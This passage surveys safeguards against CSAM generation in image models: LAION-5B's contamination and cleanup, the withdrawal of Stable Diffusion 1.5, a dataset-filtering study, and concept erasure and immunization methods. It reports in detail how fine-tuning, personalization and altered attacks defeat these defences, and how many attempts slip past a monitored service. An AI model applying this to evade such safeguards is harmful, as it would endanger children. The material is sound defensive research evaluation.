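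Hash lists cannot identify an abuse image that no organization has catalogued. To find new candidates, the team used classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches, which retrieve the pictures in the dataset most similar to a confirmed match. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA found 27 matches in one segment of the dataset, and that nearest-neighbour searches on them returned 2,773 results in total. A picture that resembles an abuse image may be legal, so these results still needed checking. The team reported its matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed them where it could.

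The search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The validated images are about one in 5.8 million entries.

It is uncertain how much so few pictures affected the models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but did not claim that they drastically changed what a model could produce beyond its ability to combine children and sexual activity. Repeated copies of the same image were a particular concern because they could reinforce a model's depiction of a specific victim.

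If the abuse images had been the main source of the problem, developers could have solved it by matching their training data against hash lists. If composition was the main source, as seems more likely given the numbers, they also had to keep images of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data, as Stability AI had attempted with version 2.0.

### Cleaning the dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on December 19, 2023, the day before the report came out. It stressed in a statement (LAION, 2023) that the datasets contained only links, not images, and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that abuse images might end up in their data.

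LAION objected to learning of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, when Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organization first, and LAION argued that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It had compared hashes from C3P, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and Thiel with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, without opening any of them.

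People with copies of the old dataset needed to know what to delete, but a published list of the illegal links would have been a directory of child abuse images. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, many of them only for being explicit. Anyone with the old version could therefore delete every entry missing from the new one without learning which few links were illegal.

LAION presented 2,236 as an upper bound and as a refutation of claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. Many of the links were probably dead by 2024, so the number that still led to abuse images was likely much lower. But the true number could exceed 2,236, because the bound covers only material that the organizations already knew about. LAION also matched images by cryptographic hash, which misses a known image after any change, even resizing.

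Cleaning the dataset could not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw "tainted models."

### Withdrawing version 1.5

Thiel's report had already recommended in December 2023 that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024). Stability AI answered that it hosted only filtered versions and had not released version 1.5. This was true, but the company had released version 1.4, which was also trained on LAION-5B.

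Version 1.5 stayed on its main Hugging Face page for eight months. In the summer of 2024, two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, began asking companies why it was still there. Their IEEE Spectrum essay, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), cites over 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the preceding month, more than any other image generator on the site. The number of users was presumably lower, since software can download the same model repeatedly.

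Runway removed the model on August 29, 2024, days after Harris contacted the company. Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention child abuse. Harris and Willner thought their questions had prompted the removal, which the timing supports, but Runway never confirmed it. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down.

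The essay also states that every model trained on LAION-5B had learned from CSAM, which is doubtful for version 2.0. Its filter had probably removed almost all the known abuse images, because they scored far above the filter's threshold of 0.1.

Version 1.5 remained easy to get. Civitai still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives, and a spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company did not know what data the model was trained on and would act only on evidence of misuse. Thorn saw no sign that other platforms had followed Runway's example. Even Hugging Face still had a copy. When the user aki0327 got an error on the original page and asked for access on the company's forum, someone replied that the page was gone and pointed to another page on the site with the same content.

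The withdrawal broke programs that fetched the model from its original address until someone changed the address, and newcomers had to look a little harder to find the model. Runway also no longer supplied it under its own name. If other large sites had removed their copies too, casual users might have given up. Thiel had roughly this in mind when he called on legitimate platforms to stop offering the model.

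"We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of C3P had told O'Brien and Hadero in 2023, because the model was already on many people's own computers. Offenders needed only one working copy, and a copy does not expire. The licence did not help Runway stop people from sharing the model, because it had granted everyone an irrevocable right to do so.

Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested that hosting sites could use hashes to recognize harmful models, as they already do with abuse images. A cryptographic hash would catch exact copies that someone uploads again, but it would miss the derivatives that most offenders used, because any further training changes the file.

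Thorn's case study also concludes that the developers of version 1.5 needed to clean their training data properly, but that doing so would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had been equally careful. Version 2.0 could have shown whether filtering made such retraining difficult enough to discourage people, but few hobbyists had a reason to try it while version 1.5 was still available.

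## A controlled test of training-data filtering

A fair test of training-data filtering compares two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Stable Diffusion 2 could not show how well filtering works, because its developers changed the text encoder at the same time as the data, and users who disliked the result could go back to version 1.5.

Creţu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion-type models from scratch on data with and without pictures of children, then tried to generate pictures of children with each. Filtering made this somewhat harder for people who could only write prompts and barely harder for people who could fine-tune the model. They published the study in December 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

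### The advice they tested

Child-safety organizations advise developers not to combine depictions of children with adult sexual content in training data. Thorn gave this advice to developers of both open and closed models in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to the US standards agency NIST. Its stated aim was "eliminating the possibility" that anyone could use a model to make sexual content depicting children.

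The final guidelines, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, were more modest. They apply this measure only to open models and set a standard of "best efforts". According to the guidelines, separating the two kinds of content will make misuse "more difficult", including for people who fine-tune the model first.

In April 2024, nine companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to the guidelines' general principles (Thorn, 2024). Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* also promises annual progress reports from 2025. But Creţu complains that many companies endorse such recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article from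 the German research centre CISPA (Koltermann, 2026).

A developer can follow the advice by removing either images of children or adult sexual content from the training data. Stability AI had removed the adult content for version 2. Creţu's group tested removing the images of children.

### Why children wearing glasses

Researchers cannot directly test whether a model produces CSAM, because making it is a crime even for them. Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce adult sexual content. A model that does both well, and is good at combining concepts, can probably produce CSAM. These checks can provide a warning sign, but they do not measure how much effort it takes to combine the two.

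Creţu and colleagues instead chose a harmless combination that they could test in full, a child wearing glasses, with glasses standing in for sexual content. A model can learn what glasses look like from pictures of adults and then put them on a child. They also reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognizable a person is and whether viewers think the person is a child.

The test is a game between a developer and an attacker. The developer trains a model, and the attacker may modify it, choose prompts and choose the starting noise. The attacker wins by generating a picture of a child wearing glasses. If winning takes much more effort with the filtered model than with the unfiltered one, the filter offers real protection.

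The group used two collections of captioned pictures from the web. CC3M provided 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face provided 34.3 million with human faces. For each collection, they trained one model on everything and another on what was left after filtering. Both models in each pair started from the same weights and went through their data in the same order. As a result, the same prompt and starting noise often produced nearly the same picture from both, with similar clothes and background, but the model trained on filtered data showed an older person.

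Training on each collection took five days on four A100 GPUs, or about 480 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what Stable Diffusion 1 needed. The researchers saved some work by training only the denoising network and reusing Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder and autoencoder, as is common in the industry.

### Finding the pictures to remove

To filter children out of training data, a developer first has to identify the pictures that show them. The researchers compared more than 20 automated methods on the dataset from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), which contains 10,000 hand-labelled pictures from CC3M. Of these, 1,675 show children, including fictional children and children whose bodies are visible but whose faces are not.

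Methods that used only the captions missed many pictures. Searching for the words "child" and "children" found 10.6% of the pictures, and a language model that read the captions found 58.8%. A model that looked at the pictures themselves found 87.9%. The best method, which flagged a picture if either the picture or its caption suggested a child, found 93.9%.

The method also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures of people that had no child in them, partly because its search for child-related words also matched parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". It removed 27.2% of all the pictures in CC3M. Based on the researchers' estimates of how many children the collection contained, about three in four of the removed pictures did not show a child.

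On LAION-Face, the most effective method found 92.4% of the children, but it relied on commercial services that would have cost an estimated $23,400 and taken years to process the collection. The group instead used the CC3M method, which found 87.3% and took nine days on eight GPUs.

The share of children that a filter misses looks small until one multiplies it by the size of a commercial dataset. About 7% of the pictures in CC3M show a child. If the same is true of a collection of two billion, and the filter misses 6.1% of those pictures, the number left is

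2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million

The filtered training sets in the experiment were much smaller, but an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

A model may need far fewer than that. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that image generators begin to imitate a particular face or artist's style after training on 200 to 600 examples. "Child" is a much broader concept than one person's face, so the range may not apply. If it does, a filter for the two-billion-picture collection would have to remove more than 99.999% of the pictures of children to leave fewer than 600.

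Better detectors may exist. Creţu and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Caetano and colleagues that reported 99.0%, but that study tested only pictures of children with captions containing words such as "children" or "family", and it did not count fictional children. Even a 1% miss rate would leave 1.4 million pictures in the larger collection.

### Counting the attempts

The group measured difficulty by the number of pictures an attacker has to generate before probably getting the one they want. Let r be the share of attempts that succeed. The chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The researchers defined Q as the smallest n for which

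1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For example, suppose 23% of attempts succeed. The chance of at least one success is 94.4% after 11 attempts, just short of the target, and 95.7% after 12, so Q is 12. If 5% succeed, Q is 59.

To estimate r, the researchers recruited 1,135 people to rate pictures online, without telling them beforehand that the pictures were computer-generated. At least three people rated each picture on a seven-point scale, from very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. The researchers counted a rating as a success if the person was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

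With prompts the researchers wrote by hand, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. A program that revised the prompts reduced Q to 9 and 7, respectively. Koltermann says filtering made up to about 10 extra attempts necessary, which implies that the unfiltered models needed only two or three.

Filtering lowered the average rating of the models' pictures by more than two points, a large drop on a seven-point scale. But a model can generate a dozen pictures in a few minutes, and someone using it at home can leave it running overnight, so even a Q of 59 would be a minor inconvenience.

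The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But some prompts worked better than others, and an attacker who noticed this would need fewer attempts than the average implies.

### Adding the children back

People with open weights can also retrain the model. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned each filtered model on 1,000 pictures of children from the original collections. The pictures did not have to show glasses, because the model had already learned about glasses from pictures of adults. Fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one GPU.

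After fine-tuning, the filtered CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed the same number as its counterpart. Fine-tuning therefore removed almost all of the extra effort caused by filtering. It did not completely undo the filter, because raters were still slightly less confident about the fine-tuned models' pictures, by 0.9 points for CC3M and 0.4 for LAION-Face.

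This result contradicts the prediction in Thorn's guidelines that separating the data would hinder fine-tuning, at least when the training data leaves out pictures of children. Such pictures are easy to find, and the model had already learned most of what it needed from pictures of adults.

Personalization, which teaches a model to depict one particular person, worked equally well with and without the filter. The researchers tested it on three child actors who became famous after the two collections were made, so the models could not have learned their faces from that data. They found no significant difference in whether raters recognized the child or thought the child was wearing glasses. This makes sense because personalization supplies the kind of pictures the filter was meant to remove.

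There is less evidence here than for fine-tuning. The group generated only 10 pictures per child with each model and had five of its own members rate them, because it considered it unethical to show strangers pictures of identifiable children. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect, but the small differences the group found do not suggest that the filter helped. For both collections, raters were slightly more confident that they recognized the child when the model had been trained on filtered data. With filtering, their confidence that the picture showed a child wearing glasses fell slightly for CC3M and rose slightly for LAION-Face.

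### Older faces

The filtered models depicted older children. Among the pictures that counted as successes, the average apparent age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. After the researchers adjusted for differences in style and picture quality, the increase was 7.9 years for CC3M and 7.3 for LAION-Face. When the program revised the prompts, the increase was about 6.5 years for both models. Fine-tuning reduced the increase to 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 for LAION-Face.

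One possible reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than toddlers, since a 16-year-old can easily pass for an adult. The pictures of children left in the data would then mostly show older children.

The query counts do not reflect this change. The researchers defined a child as anyone under 18, so a picture of a 15-year-old counted the same as one of a six-year-old. Someone who wanted a picture of a young child would have needed more than 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model, though the study did not measure how many.

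That matters because a defence can work by making a model less useful to offenders, even if they can still get some illegal pictures. Creţu and colleagues recommend judging filters this way and cite research showing that offenders differ in the ages they look for. By this standard, filtering did more against people who only write prompts than the query counts suggest, but its effect on people who fine-tune was still small.

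### A filter that misses nothing

All of these results come from filters that missed some children. To see what a perfect filter could do, the researchers chose a concept that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. The model was released in August 2022, and the concept was Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared that November.

The researchers prompted the model with Sprigatito's name and with 20 written descriptions of the character, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures from the web, it produced Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

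The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for "little cat" and the model had already learned about cats. The group therefore repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. This took more fine-tuning, but 85 of 100 attempts succeeded.

Since prompting failed to produce the missing concept, perfect filtering might keep it out of reach when a company runs the model on its own servers and does not sell fine-tuning. The experiment suggests that even perfect filtering would not be enough for open-weight models, since anyone who has pictures of the concept can add it.

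However, a cartoon cat like Sprigatito is an easy case, because Stable Diffusion's training data included many cats and older Pokémon, and Sprigatito looks much the same in every picture. A concept that resembles nothing in the training data might take many more pictures to teach. The test also involved a concept that pictures can convey directly, so it doesn't show how well filtering works for technical knowledge in text.

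### Mothers and playgrounds

Removing children also affected other things that appear in pictures with them. The group tested this with the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground".

Women in the "mother" pictures looked 12.5 years older after filtering on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. The unfiltered models had often shown mothers with babies. Removing such pictures from the training data probably left mostly older mothers with grown children. The filtered LAION-Face model was also much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so few playgrounds were left. The CC3M model did not have this problem, since more than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people.

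The researchers then tried filters that mistakenly removed fewer harmless pictures. On LAION-Face, mothers in the generated pictures no longer looked significantly older, but playgrounds were still difficult to generate. On CC3M, the new filter made playground pictures worse, although the original filter had not. Mistaken removals therefore did not cause all of the damage.

These effects barely showed up in a standard measure of overall picture quality, which changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. A developer has to check related concepts individually to find such effects, as with the missing women in DALL-E 2's output.

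### OpenAI's model without people

An earlier open model used a much broader filter. In December 2021, eight months before Stable Diffusion came out, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described a text-to-image model in *GLIDE*. They worried that people would use it for deepfakes and disinformation, so they withheld the full 3.5-billion-parameter model and published a 300-million-parameter version. They trained this version on a set of several hundred million pictures from which they had removed images of people, along with some violent images and hate symbols.

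They tried to get the smaller model to draw people but found no prompt that produced a recognizable human. They concluded that their filter had missed few enough pictures of people to be effective.

Nichol and colleagues then combined the model with a public program that uses CLIP to steer the picture toward the prompt at every step. OpenAI had trained CLIP on unfiltered data, and the combined system produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. But another public image model gave results of about the same quality when combined with CLIP, so they concluded that releasing their model would add little to what people could already do.

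This filter probably worked better against prompting because it removed all pictures of people. Software can more easily tell whether a picture contains a person than whether that person is 17 or 19. Removing adults also leaves the model with much less to build on, since a model trained on pictures of adults can use them as a starting point for generating children.

Filtering left the model unable to draw people, which most users would not accept. Stable Diffusion 2 had received complaints just for drawing them badly. The filtered model was also worse at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, though the two datasets differed in other ways too. Nichol and colleagues did not report trying to fine-tune the filtered model to draw people.

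### How far the results carry over

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The main doubts about this conclusion are over the size of their models, the stand-in they chose and how they defined success.

The researchers used small models and trained each filtered model only once. They argue that a commercial model would make an attacker's task easier, because a larger dataset leaves more pictures of children behind after filtering and a larger model combines concepts better. They cite the drop in Q from 12 on CC3M to 9 on the larger LAION-Face as evidence. But Q could also have dropped because the filter missed about twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face, or because LAION-Face consists entirely of pictures with faces.

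They also tested only the Stable Diffusion 1 design, reusing one of its published models for the Pokémon experiment. They expect similar results with newer designs because the filter acts on the data, not the network. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) later found a larger effect from filtering with a different design in *Pristine Models*. They trained models on CC12M, a collection several times the size of CC3M, with and without 11 restricted categories that included weapons, cartoon characters and children. The unfiltered model produced the requested restricted content for 56.4% of prompts, and the filtered model for 5.9%. If every prompt had the average chance of success, Q would rise from 4 to 50.

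These figures are not directly comparable with Creţu's because they average over 11 categories, only some of which involve children, and because a computer judged the pictures. The filter also removed about 38% of the collection, and the filtered model followed harmless prompts less well, scoring 79.3 instead of 84.2 on one standard test. Still, the study suggests that filtering can hinder prompting considerably more than Creţu's results indicate.

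Sundara Rajan and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost quality. They trained a model on all the data, but directed what it learned about the restricted categories into a separate part of the network, which the developer can remove before release. With that part removed, the model scored 82.3 on the same test and produced restricted content for 13.3% of prompts. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what they had removed.

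It is harder to assess how well glasses stand in for CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while CSAM can involve bodies and poses that never appear on a child in the model's training data. Combining those may be harder, and if so, the study overstates how easily a filtered model could produce CSAM. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, which no one can lawfully test.

For fine-tuning, though, there is evidence from real offenders, who already relied mostly on retrained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They would therefore not need to learn anything new to get around a filter.

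A low Q shows that a defence is weak, but determined offenders may be willing to wait days for a result, so a high Q does not show that it is strong. Q also does not measure the effect on people who never wanted such a picture. According to Thorn, separating the data also makes an innocent prompt less likely to produce abusive content by accident. The experiment did not measure this benefit, which applies to open models too, since most people who download one have no reason to add the missing pictures.

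The extra attempts matter more when a company monitors requests than when someone runs the model at home, where nobody is monitoring. If the company notices 10% of forbidden requests, an attacker who needs three attempts has a 73% chance of going unnoticed, while one who needs 12 has a 28% chance.

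## Erasing concepts from a trained model

Concept erasure, which edits a finished model's weights, seemed likely to avoid the main drawbacks of earlier safeguards. Unlike training-data filtering, it doesn't require the developer to train a new model, and unlike an output filter, it is built into the file that people download.

Concept erasure works fairly well against ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning undoes most of these edits, sometimes by accident. Methods for preventing this have held up poorly against attacks the developers had not planned for.

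### Steering without changing the weights

Concept erasure grew out of a technique that did not change the model's weights. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. A process called guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which reflects the prompt's effect, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

*Safe Latent Diffusion*, which first appeared in November 2022, adds a third prediction for a list of unwanted things such as violence, nudity and drug use. When the prompt moves the picture toward something on the list, the program steers it away. Users can choose among four strengths. The weakest removes superficial blood splatters, while the strongest may put a nude figure in a dress.

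To test the technique, its developers created Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that later studies have often reused. They searched Lexica, an online collection of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 words and phrases related to hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and three other categories. For each search, they collected the prompts used to make up to 250 pictures, then removed duplicates. An automated scorer found toxic language in only 1.5% of the prompts, so a filter that looked for offensive words would have missed nearly all of them.

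Without steering, 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts were inappropriate, according to two classifiers. The weakest steering setting reduced this to 29% and the strongest to 9%. The classifiers' false-alarm rate was also about 9%, so many of the remaining pictures may have been harmless. A standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting. But people who compared the pictures usually rated the steered ones at least as good.

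The steering is an extra calculation during generation, so a home user can leave it out, just like the original output filter. Steering also depends on the model having learned what to avoid, so its developers advised against removing all inappropriate pictures from training data. They gave this advice in the same month that Stability AI released version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. But in the steering developers' tests, the method worked even better on version 2.0 than on the unfiltered model.

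### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a similar push into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts with two copies of the denoising network. One stays frozen and acts as a teacher, while the other learns to match this target:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

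Here z_t is the noisy grid at step t, c is the text naming the unwanted concept, such as "nudity", θ* is the frozen weights, and θ is the weights being edited. The original network's noise prediction is ε_θ*(z_t, t) without a prompt and ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) with the concept as its prompt. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the concept shifts the picture. ESD subtracts that difference, multiplied by a chosen strength η, so the edited network's prediction for the concept points away from the concept.

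Suppose that for one cell of the grid the original network predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.8 for "nudity". With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2. When someone asks the edited model for nudity, guidance amplifies the step from 0.5 down to 0.2, and the picture moves away from nudity.

The developer doesn't need to collect any pictures, because the model generates its own training examples from the name of the concept. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 small updates, which took negligible computing compared with training a model from scratch.

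They also had to choose which weights to edit. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, erased Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and mostly left other artists alone. Because the model often draws nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, changing those layers would not have been enough to erase it. They edited the other layers instead, so that the erasure did not depend on the prompt's wording.

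On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. ESD reduced this by 83%, to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417.

"Exposed body parts" includes feet, bellies and armpits. Ahn and Jung later ran the same detector on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, and these parts made up 482 of the 851 detections. ESD did better on the parts that matter most, cutting detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks from 369 to 28.

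Stronger erasure did more damage to the model's other abilities. With η = 1, the edited model's accuracy at drawing ordinary objects fell by 7%. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but accuracy on objects fell by 34%. Some concepts were also hard to remove. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the model often left out the crosses but still drew the church.

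"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" states that its method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights" and presents the edited models as safe to distribute. It supports this with results from prompting the edited models, but someone with the weights can do more than prompt them.

*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes ESD's objective as a central building block that many later methods reuse. But Ahn and Jung note that researchers have since recovered erased concepts without retraining the model.

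### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

Fine-tuning a model on pictures of an erased concept can bring the concept back. Zheng and Yeh (2023) found in *IMMA* that models edited with ESD relearned an artist's style after a few passes through a small set of pictures. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning can also teach a model concepts that weren't in its original training data.

More surprisingly, an erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven different methods, fine-tuned each edited model on harmless pictures without those concepts, and measured how often the model could draw them before and after fine-tuning.

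They ran four tests. In the first, they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In the second, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on pictures of things like trout, roses and lobsters. In the third, they erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on pictures of other fictional characters. In the last, they erased violence, hate, harassment and self-harm and fine-tuned on pictures from I2P prompts that had never produced an inappropriate image in earlier checks.

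The table shows results for four of the methods. Each pair of numbers gives the share of test images showing the erased concept before and after fine-tuning. In the last column, the pairs give the share of images that a classifier judged inappropriate.

| Method | Celebrities | Cars, ships, birds | Iron Man | Violence, hate, etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
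| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The other three methods all ended above 89% on celebrities. ESD also failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where celebrities went from 29.1% to 92.9%.

EraseDiff's results on objects are the most worrying for a developer. The erasure looked almost perfect before fine-tuning, so a test at that point would not have revealed the problem. But fine-tuning on some pictures of trout and roses was enough to make the model generate cars again.

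Unified Concept Editing (UCE) held up best. It calculates a single change to the cross-attention layers, rather than training the model step by step. The change makes the network treat unwanted words as something more general, so a celebrity's name might come to mean just "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this direct remapping makes UCE robust.

But UCE's apparent stability in the last column means little, because UCE had erased very little to begin with. Its rate was 64.9%, on prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time in earlier checks. Remapping works for a name, which a prompt has to contain, but much less well for violence, which a model may draw in response to many different words. UCE was also weaker than ESD against nudity in Ahn and Jung's comparison, with 216 detections to ESD's 105.

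An erased concept sometimes appeared when the prompt asked for something else. For example, one fine-tuned model drew a car when asked for an airplane. This happened on fewer than 1% of prompts for every method.

Fine-tuning on pictures of trout may bring back cars because erasure hides a concept without removing everything the concept is built from. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) give the example of "skin", which a model still has to draw after a developer erases "nudity" and which makes nudity easier to relearn. Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical version of this idea, using a much simpler, linear model in which the erased concept is a set of directions. Fine-tuning also pushes the weights in certain directions, and where the two sets overlap, it partly restores what the developer erased. They acknowledge that they have not shown this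 analysis holds for real image generators.

Their experiments don't show how often this happens in practice either, and three of the four used fine-tuning pictures broadly similar to the erased concept. However, *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), by a second group, also reports that suppressed content such as nudity can reappear after fine-tuning on harmless data. It warns that the same can happen when companies let customers fine-tune models without giving them the weights. Those companies can at least test each fine-tuned model before a customer uses it, but the developer of an open model can't test the versions other people make. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model on pictures of roses has no particular reason to check it for nudity.

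### Making a model hard to retrain

If fine-tuning is the problem, a developer might try to make the model bad at learning the forbidden concept. Zheng and Yeh called this immunization. Their method, IMMA, plays out an attack in advance and adjusts the weights to spoil it:

max_θ L(x₁, c; θ, φ*), where φ* = argmin_φ L(x₂, c; θ, φ)

L is the training error on the unwanted concept c, and x₁ and x₂ are separately drawn sets of pictures showing that concept. The right-hand part simulates an attacker who adjusts the weights φ to minimize the error. The left-hand part represents the developer, who looks for released weights θ that keep the error large even after the attack. Alternating between the two should produce a model on which fine-tuning makes little progress. Simulating a full attack in every round would take too much computing, so IMMA simulates only one step.

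Zheng and Yeh measured how well immunization worked by comparing pictures from two attacked models, one immunized and one not. For example, if the unprotected model's pictures score 0.60 for similarity to an artist's real work and the immunized model's score 0.45, immunization has reduced similarity by 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

Gao and colleagues tried to train the model so that relearning nudity would damage its ability to draw related harmless concepts such as skin, leaving the attacker with a model that draws people badly. Their published examples use SDXL, a larger model by Stability AI. In these examples, the erased characters and styles did not properly return after 100 steps of fine-tuning.

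Immunization can also harm the model for everyone else. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) report in *GIFT* that IMMA kept an attacked model producing pure noise, but also made the model much worse at drawing unrelated things and at learning harmless new ones. Their own method alternates between disrupting what the network has learned about the forbidden concept and retraining it on safe pictures. They adapted the disruption step from work on language models.

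The methods were compared by fine-tuning versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Van Gogh's style. A model edited with ESD had relearned the style by step 100. GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the model produced near-copies of the training pictures but still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. GIFT kept image quality on safe concepts close to the original model's. For objects, GIFT generally gave less protection than IMMA but more than an unprotected model had.

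Surviving six times as many steps is a clear improvement, but personalizing an image model takes only minutes, so the extra steps would not delay an attacker much. Abdalla and colleagues also ran this test themselves, against an attack they chose. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) has the same limitation, since it presents both an attack that reversed leading erasure methods and a new method that withstood that attack better.

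### An outside test

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested other researchers' immunization methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They examined IMMA and two newer methods for image generators: CLAMP, whose developers designed it to last through thousands of fine-tuning steps, and MIMA, which protects against several concepts at once. They first attacked each model in the way the method's developers had expected. Then they changed the training data, the fine-tuning procedure or the form of the weights the attack started from.

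Against the expected attack, IMMA reduced similarity to the artist's style by 18% to 24%, depending on the artist, and CLAMP reduced it by 18% to 40%. Every variation on the attack weakened both methods. Changing a single training setting shrank the reduction to 1% to 5% for IMMA and 1% to 24% for CLAMP. MIMA went from an average reduction of 21% to an increase of 5%, so the immunized models learned the forbidden styles slightly better than unprotected ones did.

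Li and colleagues also tested whether the defender could adapt. They immunized models against several wordings of the training captions instead of one, and against the changed training setting itself, but neither approach restored the protection.

Immunization is difficult because the developer has to commit to one set of weights, while an attacker can keep trying approaches until one works. It trains the model against a simulated attacker, and these results suggest that the model mostly learns to stop that one. CLAMP still did noticeably better than IMMA, but its effect varied too much for a developer to rely on. After the training setting changed, it kept more than half of its effect for one of the five artists and about a twentieth for another.

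The image-generation tests covered only artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the results might differ for sexual content. The tests did not include GIFT, so the evidence for its 600-step figure still comes only from its developers' experiments.

In all these studies, researchers immunized versions of Stable Diffusion that were already public. None of the studies identifies a widely used open model that its developer released with such protection. Because the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still in circulation, only the developer of a new model could benefit from immunization, and would have to accept any resulting loss of image quality for all users.

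Plain erasure is more useful on a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning. Ahn and Jung got the best plain-erasure results in their comparison by retraining only the text encoder, which took 90 seconds. Detections on the I2P prompts fell from 851 to 16, and the standard measure of image quality did not get worse. They tested the method against people who craft prompts to get around it, including some with full access to the model, but not against fine-tuning.

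## Community retraining and the sites that host it

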